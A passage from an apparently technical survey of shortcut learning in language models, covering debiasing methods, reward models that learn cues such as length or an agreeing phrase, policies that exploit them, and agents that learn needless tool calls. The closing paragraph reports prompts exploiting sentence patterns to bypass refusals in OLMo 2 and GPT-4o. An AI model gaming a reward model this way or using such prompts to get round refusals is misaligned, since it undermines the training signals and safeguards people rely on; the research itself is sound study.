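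Another reply is to keep updating the model that writers try to fool. Once a model has trained on one round of examples, the trick that worked in that round should stop working, so writers have to find others. ANLI has only three rounds. Wallace and colleagues (2022) collected 20 rounds of inference examples and compared them with examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set written by experts. This is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 14.8%. All the rounds used the same small set of premises, so the writers could explore each one thoroughly. A dataset covering many topics would need far more examples to reach the same depth.

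## Remedies that need no counterfactual training set

A developer who can't collect edited or adversarial examples can still change how a model learns from existing data, or correct its predictions after training. The choice of method depends mainly on whether anyone has recorded the spurious cue in each example, and on whether the developer can retrain the model or only run it.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

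If the cue is on record for every training example, training can target the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g E_g [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

E_g is the average over the training examples in group g, and each group is a combination of label and cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

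Training only on the currently worst group is unstable, because that group keeps changing. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight q_g for every group and adjusts it gradually:

1. Pick a group g at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the model with the example's gradient multiplied by q_g.

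Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After ten updates for each group, the group with the higher loss has a weight of 0.73. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the training time.

Group DRO fails if a large network is trained until it fits all its training data. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is no high-loss group left to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI until it fitted the data, worst-group test accuracy was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training. Stopping early raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7% with group DRO, but only to 66.0% with ordinary training. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 81.4%, 1.4 points below that of ordinary training.

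Fixed weights are simpler than group DRO but did worse. Sampling all groups at equal rates gave a worst-group accuracy of only 64.8% on MultiNLI, apparently because the model fit the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by lowering a group's weight once its loss falls below the others'.

Models also tend to overfit small groups more than large ones. One version of the method therefore adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, so the amount added for a group of 100 examples is ten times that for a group of 10,000. On the Waterbirds photos, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

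### Retraining only the last layer

Recording the cue for every example in a training set takes a lot of work. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that recording it for a small set is often enough, because networks tend to learn the label-relevant content even when their predictions follow the cue.

Their evidence comes partly from Waterbirds, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training photos. A network trained normally on these photos had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced photos. The first network could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

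This finding qualifies Shah and colleagues' results on simplicity bias. Kirichenko and colleagues used images similar to Shah's, each with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, networks scored 0% in the worst group. But a logistic regression on the networks' internal features could still identify the harder picture, unless the pictures were photos of cars and trucks, the hardest kind they tried. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training examples, the regression could identify those too.

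The remedy, deep feature reweighting, follows from this:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take a small set of examples, preferably ones the network has not seen, with equal numbers from each group.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to this set. The new layer is a logistic regression on the features that the rest of the network computes.

The only setting to tune is the strength of a penalty on the new layer's weights. The table compares the results for BERT, in per cent.

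| Training | Group labels | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments and got three-quarters of its gain on MultiNLI, with far fewer group labels.

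### Learning from a biased model's mistakes

Without group labels for training, a developer can use a deliberately biased model to find the examples that contradict the cue. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, with enough regularisation that it does not memorise everything.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. Call this set E.
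3. Train a second model to minimise λ Σ_E ℓ + Σ_rest ℓ, where λ is greater than 1.

Suppose an actor's name agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 reviews and the first model uses only the name. E then contains exactly the 50 exceptions. With λ at 19, they have the same total weight as the other 950 reviews, so the name no longer helps predict the label.

In practice, E also contains mislabelled and ambiguous texts, which get the same extra weight. The developer still needs group labels for a validation set to choose settings such as λ. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments, but its average accuracy on MultiNLI was four points below that of ordinary training.

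A product of experts uses the biased model's probabilities instead of its mistakes. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, designed this kind of ensemble for cues that a model can't simply ignore because the task also needs them. Word overlap in natural language inference is an example. The developer first trains a bias-only model, which sees only the cue or a part of the input such as the hypothesis. If b(y) is its probability for label y and p(y) is the main model's, the combined probability is

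p̂(y) = p(y) b(y) / Σ_k p(k) b(k)

where the sum runs over the labels k. Training updates only the main model, to raise p̂ for the correct label. At test time, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses p alone.

In the example with 1,000 reviews, a bias-only model learns to assign 95% probability to the label that the name suggests. The main model initially gives each label 50%, so p̂ for the correct label is 0.95 on the 950 typical reviews and 0.05 on the 50 exceptions. Each typical review then contributes a gradient of size 0.05, and each exception contributes one of size 0.95. The totals are equal (950 × 0.05 = 47.5 and 50 × 0.95 = 47.5) and act in opposite directions on the name's weight. They cancel, so the main model does not learn to use the name.

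This works because the two models' log-odds are added, just as an ideal learner's log-odds are the sum of a content term and a cue term. If the bias-only model supplies the cue term, the main model has only the content left to learn. But if the bias-only model also picks up label-relevant content, the main model will underuse that content. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier, for example, had learned that people, unlike campaigns, are sentient.

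### One comparison, two rankings

Ravuru and Srivastava tested these remedies on the same models and cues. The small programs that detect each cue also sorted the training examples into groups, so nobody had to label groups by hand. Last-layer retraining used equal numbers of examples with and without each cue for every label. The bias-only model received only a list of the cues present in each text. One version of the product of experts also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label.

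The table gives overall accuracy on HANS for models trained on MNLI, and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | BERT, HANS | RoBERTa, HANS | BERT, CivilComments | RoBERTa, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | no gain | no gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
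| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2 | 72.5 | not run | not run |

The weighted product of experts was the best remedy on HANS, and last-layer retraining was the best on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava left Just Train Twice out of the CivilComments tests because BERT misclassified only about 3% of examples, which they considered too few for the second stage to converge. Kirichenko and colleagues list a score of 69.3% for Just Train Twice on that dataset, which suggests that the problem depends on how the first model is trained.

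Even the best result on HANS leaves most of the problem unsolved. On the examples where a heuristic gives the wrong answer, replacing ordinary training with the weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 10% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 1% to 19% for subsequences, and from 5% to 35% for constituents. Guessing would give 50%.

Ravuru and Srivastava explain the reversal by the kind of shortcut in each task. A new last layer can only change how much each existing feature counts. In CivilComments, the main shortcuts are mentions of identity groups, which correlate with the toxic label. The encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so the new layer can reduce the weight of the mentions. In natural language inference, the shortcuts are patterns of words spread over all three labels. To recognize that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor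 paid the actor", a model needs a feature for who paid whom. If the encoder has not learned one, retraining the last layer cannot supply it. A product of experts changes the training of the whole network, so it can push the encoder to learn such features.

A model can respond less to a cue without having learned what to use in its place. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT with the edits they used to detect shortcuts, last-layer retraining reduced the effect of removing the cues by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts. Yet only the product of experts clearly improved BERT's score on HANS.

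Two other results complicate the explanation. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by almost nine points in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, but in Ravuru and Srivastava's it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on negation from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced nine cues at once instead of one, and they took the balanced examples from the training data, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found to work less well than held-out data. Either difference could have contributed. The retrained layer can also be unstable. With Kirichenko and colleagues' original settings, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 52%, 72% and 80% in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

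The ranking on CivilComments also depends on the list of cues. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information, all of them insults, the product of experts reached 69.3% and last-layer retraining 64.8%. This reverses the order in the table, though the retraining runs varied too much to be sure of it. With the longer-range cues that include identity terms, the product of experts was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identity groups but less accurate on toxic ones, because it had weakened the link between identity and toxicity too much.

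### Averaging over the values of the cue

People who use a model often can't retrain it. Matton and colleagues correct its predictions at test time by a method they call counterfactual test-time augmentation. An editor, which can be a simple program or another language model, rewrites the text once for each possible value of the cue and leaves the rest alone. The model classifies every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

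f_w(x) = Σ_s w_s M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the text x with the cue set to s, M is the model's probability of a positive label, and the weights w_s sum to 1. If the weights are the same for every text, the result cannot depend on the cue's original value, because the editor produces the same set of versions whatever that value was.

Suppose again that an actor's name appears in 95% of positive training reviews and 5% of negative ones. The table shows what a model would predict for three reviews if it had learned this distribution exactly.

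| Probability from the content alone | With the name | Without the name | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The averages rank the reviews correctly but are too close to one half. The cue shifts the log-odds of every review by the same amount, so a review with stronger praise gets a higher probability in each column, and averaging with fixed weights preserves that order. The probabilities are too close to one half because the average gives both versions equal weight, although one of them would have been much rarer in training.

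The correct weights are the probabilities of each cue value given the content. A review whose content gives it a 20% chance of being positive would contain the name with probability 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23. Weighting the predictions with and without the name by 0.23 and 0.77 gives 0.23 × 0.83 + 0.77 × 0.01 ≈ 0.20, which matches the original 20%.

These weights depend on the training data, which the user normally doesn't have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text as a piece of writing. This requires a model that has learned to predict the texts as well as the labels, and an editor whose versions are equally natural, since a clumsy rewrite would get a low probability whatever the cue. They therefore run three checks on a batch of unlabelled texts:

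- Changing the cue must shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. Otherwise the choice of weights hardly matters.
- The typical text must not have more than 80% of its weight on the same cue value.
- The estimated weight of the cue value that the classifier links to the positive label must rise with the model's average log-odds for the text, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

If any check fails, the procedure uses equal weights.

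### Results on a reversed split

Matton and colleagues tested the correction on their six fine-tuned models with both cues reversed. The cues were the user's opinion of a maths solution and the gender of the person in a biography. The table gives the average AUROC, a ranking score on which guessing would get 0.5. Fine-tuning "on all tokens" trained the models to predict the input text as well as the label.

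| Method | Maths, all tokens | Occupations, all tokens | Maths, label only | Occupations, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Estimated weights | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Weights chosen by the checks | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

With the checks, the correction raised the score from 0.06 to 0.73 on maths and from 0.27 to 0.93 on occupations for models trained on all tokens. Balanced training scored 0.69 and 0.94, so the correction did about as well without labelled data or retraining. It may have done better on maths because the estimated weights themselves contain information. A model that has learned the cue assigns a higher probability to "I think this solution is correct" after a solution that looks correct.

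In the models trained only on labels, estimated weights did worse than equal weights. The theory predicts this, because those models had not learned how often each cue value occurs with each kind of content. The checks selected equal weights for all of these models.

On maths with label-only training, equal weights scored 0.68 and balanced training scored 0.79, although in theory equal weights should rank examples as well as the ideal predictor that ignores the cue. The theory assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. A model that relies heavily on the cue may have learned less about the content, and averaging can't correct this because it only cancels the cue's influence.

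A model can also rank solutions well but misclassify many of them. With equal weights and training on all tokens, the models graded only 52% of the maths solutions correctly at the usual threshold of 0.5. In training, two of the opinion sentence's three values, "correct" and "unsure", appeared mostly with correct solutions. A solution with a 20% chance of being correct would therefore get an average of (0.83 + 0.83 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.56 and be graded as correct. The checked weights raised accuracy to 60%.

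Correcting for a cue lowers performance when the test data has the same correlation as the training data. In that case, the uncorrected models scored 0.96 on maths and the corrected ones scored 0.73.

The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. On the reversed maths test, their score rose from 0.11 to 0.61. These models had not been trained on the planted correlation, so their tendency to agree with the user's opinion must have come from elsewhere. On occupations, where they relied less on gender, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

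The evidence covers two tasks and models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, each trained with a single random seed. The user also has to know the cue and all its values. In the maths task, a program could swap the opinion sentence without error. In the biographies task, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and titles, Claude Sonnet checked each rewrite, and the researchers discarded those that failed. A cue like a review's topic would be much harder to edit without changing the content.

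### Correcting predictions without knowing the cue

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, propose a test-time correction that needs neither a known cue nor an editor. It reads the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" at each layer by passing the layer's hidden state through the model's output matrix. It then compares an early layer with the last one:

- If both prefer the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set threshold, the method strengthens that answer.
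- If both prefer "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
- Otherwise, it leaves the prediction alone.

Sakib and colleagues tested this on hospital discharge summaries, asking Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient had one of 16 diseases. The correction fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and broke 1.3% of its correct predictions. It also reduced the model's reliance on gender, although nobody had specified gender as a cue. Changing a single gender word had altered 53.5% of hypertension predictions, and the correction lowered this to 38.0%.

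Most of the reliance on gender therefore remained. If gender is known to be the cue and the edits are accurate, averaging over both versions with equal weights would remove the inconsistency completely. Sakib and colleagues' method is more useful when nobody knows which cue is responsible, but it requires access to the model's internal layers.

### What each method needs

The table lists the requirements. "Labels" means the correct answers for the task.

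| Method | Data | Known cue | Access to the model | Extra work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Labels and cue values for all training examples | Yes | All weights, for training | None |
| Last-layer retraining | Labels for training, plus cue values for a small balanced set | Yes | Last layer and the features that feed it | None |
| Just Train Twice | Labels for training, plus cue values for a validation set | For tuning only | All weights, for training two models | None |
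| Product of experts | Labels for training | Yes, to build the bias-only model | All weights, for training | None |
| Averaging over edits | Unlabelled texts, only for checking estimated weights | Yes, with all its values | Answer probabilities, plus text probabilities for estimated weights | One edit and one run per cue value |
| Trajectory-guided steering | Some labels, to choose two settings | No | Hidden states of every layer | One extra pass through the model |

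## Shortcuts learned from preference data and reinforcement learning

Chat models and agents get much of their later training from preferences and rewards instead of class labels. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer. The chat model, called the policy at this stage, then learns to write answers that get high scores.

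A reward model is a kind of classifier and can learn shortcuts like any other. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. If long answers, answers with headings, or answers that agree with the user tend to win the comparisons, the reward model learns to give points for these features.

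The next stage makes the problem worse. A classifier meets a cue only when somebody else's text contains it, but a policy writes its own text and can put the cue into every answer. Policy training usually maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the cost of moving. Suppose that the preferred answer begins with "Yes, you are right" in 80% of the training pairs, and the rejected answer does in the other 20%. An ideal reward model adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points for the phrase. Among equally good answers, the best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(1.39/β), which equals 4^(1/β). If the starting model used the phrase 10% of the time, the new policy uses it 64% of the time when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.1. Real training stops before it reaches this optimum,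 but it moves in the same direction.

### Cues in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery stages of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on preferred and rejected answers in six subsets. These stages express suspected cues as small programs.

| Subset | Cues found |
|---|---|
| Focus | Mostly length and formatting, which marked the rejected answers |
| Safety | Refusals, above all apologetic ones (odds ratio 161) |
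| Ties | Length (odds ratio 2.0) |
| Math | An opening in the manner of a teacher |
| Factuality | Markdown headers |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

These are correlations in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model here, so the results do not show that reward models use these cues. Some of the cues may also not be spurious. When a request is dangerous, for example, refusing may be what makes an answer better, in which case the refusal is label-relevant content.

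### Training a reward model on edited answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adapted counterfactual augmentation to reward models. Their method, Crome, does not require anyone to name the cues:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version in each pair counts as the preferred one.
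3. Some pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, get a new question that has nothing to do with either answer. The correct label is then a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. Only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about stay in the training set.

The rewrites in step 2 work like label-flipping edits, but they often change a cue as well. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The ties are meant to correct this. Neither answer helps with an unrelated question, so the longer one should not score higher.

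The loss has one term for each kind of pair:

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(δ) + log σ(−δ)]

Here Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, δ is the difference between two tied answers, and λ is 1 in the experiments. Each tie contributes 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they are two points apart. (The equation in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences between tied answers.)

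The ties do not guarantee that the reward model will ignore length on ordinary questions. A flexible network could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off-topic, so the model has to be tested on ordinary questions.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on the original RewardBench of reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons that do not depend on the question.

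| Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement is in safety and reasoning. On Chat-Hard, which contains the more difficult chat comparisons, Crome scored one to three points below RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and reward-model type.

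The reWordBench benchmark tests reliance on a cue more directly than RewardBench does. It changes the wording or layout of RewardBench examples without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome beat RRM and ordinary training on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Crome's accuracy was still about 20% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was about 22% lower, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

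Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers from the same chat model. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that exploits a shortcut. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases, preferred the ordinary model's in 22%, and judged the rest to be ties. Crome's lead was smaller with four candidates, at 28% to 14%. Choosing among answers is a weaker test of a reward model than training a policy against it.

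Training with any of these kinds of tie worked better than training on rewrites alone. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties were those in which the language model had raised the rejected answer to the quality of the preferred one while keeping its style. Such a pair is close to a label-preserving edit, and it trains the reward model to ignore style even when the question is relevant.

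### Penalizing dependence on the cue

It is hard to write a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer that differs in nothing but length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, who are not the team behind CAT, therefore make no edits. They use a penalty based on the theory of counterfactual invariance, which requires the cue to be known. They sort answers into bins by the value of the cue, such as their length, and minimize

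−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

where y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected answers, and P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m. The sum runs over pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. A conditional version compares only answers with the same label, preferred or rejected.

In one experiment, they put "Yes, you are right" at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in 20%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase.

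| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The conditional penalty worked better, as the theory predicts when the label comes before the cue. The label came first here because the experimenters placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the score counts a prompt only if every answer to it contains the phrase. If the phrase were equally likely in every answer, a score of 19.8% would mean that the policy still used it 97% of the time, compared with 99.8% under the ordinary reward model. The true change may be much larger if the phrase is more likely for some prompts than for others, but the score cannot show this. The prompts also always suggested the correct answer, so the experiment measures use of a stock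 phrase, not deference to a user who is wrong.

A second experiment recast sentiment classification as a choice between two answers, with training data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy to at least 97%, from a range of 59% to 79%. On IMDB, it reduced the bias by about two-thirds on average but also lowered accuracy from about 74% to 59%, so the bias may have fallen only because the model was guessing. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on IMDB to about 88% but removed much less of the bias.

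Wang and colleagues also report a better trade-off between length and quality than with a simple length penalty, and less discrimination in decisions that mention a person's race, gender or age. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes another approach, which splits the reward model's representation into two parts. The first part predicts preferences, and adversarial training removes reward information from the second.

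### Unnecessary tool calls

Reinforcement learning can also create shortcuts without a learned reward model. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to build an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The agent was trained on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems, where code helps. Its reward depended only on the final answer and was 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

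In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every factual question or every maths problem. Three cues suggested searching: a made-up source label for a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in search-based systems. Three others, such as the header of a notebook cell, suggested programming.

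After training with a search cue on the factual questions, the agent received maths problems with and without that cue. The table shows how often it searched, in per cent. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems not used in the training.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
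| Reference tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

The largest effect was an increase of 39.2 points. Checking only final answers would have missed it, because an agent can make a useless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems with the web index label and 84.4% without it.

Programming cues on the maths problems had no comparable effect on the use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent forms a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. The agent's validation accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

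The training algorithm makes this plausible. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If searching often turns a wrong answer into a right one, GRPO reinforces searching on questions that contain the cue. It does not reinforce running code if doing so makes little difference to the answer's correctness.

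But the programming cues might simply have been weaker, so the researchers swapped the two sets of cues to check. The table gives the range of the cue's effect on calls to the wrong tool, in percentage points.

| | Added to factual questions | Added to maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search cues | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Programming cues | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

Agents trained without any cue also showed differences of up to 5.3 points, so only the search cues on factual questions had a clear effect. Shortcuts seem to have formed only when the tool was useful and the cue's meaning suited it. The evidence for the role of competence is limited because the experiment had only two tools, which also differed in many other ways. Training lasted only 30 updates, about two passes through the data. With longer training, agents might learn to link even an unsuitable cue to a tool.

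The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. With the answer tags, the effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the examples fitted the pattern, about 12 when 80% or 90% did, and close to zero when 70% or fewer did. Yang and colleagues call this a threshold, but they tested it with one cue and used a single random seed per run.

Their remedy is to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer:

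total reward = task reward − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges each tool call, counting it as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without that tool. Two unnecessary calls cancel out the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of maths problems, with or without a cue, and its accuracy on them did not fall. The published results for the penalty cover only maths, so they do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

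### Prompts that differ only in race or gender

A cue in the prompt can also affect the content of an answer. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. In about two-thirds of the pairs, such as those asking for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer.

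The researchers, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 conversations that didn't mention people. This model treated the two versions of a prompt alike but was not very helpful. Training it further using ordinary GRPO with Skywork, an open reward model, made its answers more helpful but lowered its scores on all four measures of equal treatment across groups: the substance of the advice, the ability the answer assumes, its tone, and whether it adds uninvited remarks about race or gender.

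The reward model is part of the cause. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both prompts of a pair. Skywork gave the answer a higher score under the "white" prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 74%, with an average difference of about 0.24 points in both cases. This constant preference doesn't affect GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt. However, answers also scored slightly higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Training with GRPO can therefore increase the reward by tailoring answers to the group.

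The obvious correction is to make the average reward equal for the two prompts. But a Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from comparisons within a prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. Demir and colleagues solve this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the policy's answers to them, and τ a program that swaps words such as "she" and "he". The transformed reward-matching loss is

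½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Suppose that x mentions a woman and x′ a man. Under x, the answers written for women average 5.0 points, and those written for men, reworded to refer to a woman, average 4.6. Under x′, the answers written for men average 5.4, and those written for women, reworded to refer to a man, average 5.2. The two gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.10. If the reward model gives every answer under x′ an extra point, the loss stays the same. A direct comparison of the original answers would change, from 5.0 against 5.4 to 5.0 against 6.4. Training subtracts a correction based on the two gaps from the ordinary GRPO rewards.

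The researchers compared this objective with three others:

- Response matching penalizes differences in the probabilities of the next word. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model inserted short remarks about the person's group.
- Reward symmetrization averages an answer's scores under both prompts. It does not penalize a gap between them, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 beats one with 5 and 5.
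- Untransformed reward matching compares average scores across prompts. Its answers still differed in substance and in how they referred to identity.

All the objectives reached similar helpfulness, and the transformed version treated the groups most equally in open-ended answers. The objectives slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none restored the starting model's invariance.

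Matching the groups' average scores is a weak requirement, because a warm answer for one group and a brisk one for the other could earn the same score. The word-swapping program also misses names and other indirect signs of a person's group. The language models that judged the open-ended answers were given one answer at a time and had to infer the other version of the prompt, so they could have missed differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

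### When the attribute matters to the answer

Invariance is the wrong goal when the attribute changes what a correct answer contains. A request for notable female filmmakers should not get the same list as a request for male ones, and a person's sex can affect a medical risk. Demir and colleagues classify 379 pairs this way. For another 466 pairs, such as requests for advice before a blind date, they accept either a tailored or a neutral answer.

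Demir and colleagues also trained models on all three classes together, applying the transformed objective only to pairs where the answer should stay the same. This preserved the quality of answers that should differ, whereas ordinary GRPO reduced it. The method therefore depends on how the pairs are classified. A language model classified them using rules that the researchers developed with experts. The researchers acknowledge that these are contestable value judgements, and for that reason they decided not to release their evaluation rubrics.

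Length and agreement with the user are both sometimes good reasons for a higher score. A complicated question may need a long answer, so a penalty that forces long and short answers to have the same distribution of scores can penalize the reward model for scoring answers correctly. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so a reward model that ignored agreement altogether would be as mistaken as one that always rewarded it. The reward for agreement should depend on whether the user's claim is true. Learning this requires training pairs in which the claim changes from true to false while the user's confidence and wording stay the same.

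### Comparing post-training methods

No method of training on preferences seems to avoid shortcuts in general. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Stronger spurious correlations often lowered performance. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

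Gui and Ji (2025) proposed causality-aware post-training, which identifies the events in a question and then intervenes on them so that the model cannot rely on familiar associations to answer. Models with about 3 billion parameters, trained this way on only 100 examples, outperformed larger models on two reasoning benchmarks. One of these was CLADDER, but a model can score highly on CLADDER using only surface features of the text, so gains there are weak evidence of better causal reasoning.

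Instruction data can also link grammar to subject matter. If questions about geography usually follow one sentence pattern, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of geography, whatever the words mean. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., 2025) found that such links lowered the accuracy of OLMo 2 models on factual questions. Prompts that exploited these links could also bypass the refusals of a safety-trained OLMo 2 model and GPT-4o, which suggests that the models had learned to refuse partly based on sentence pattern instead of what was being requested.

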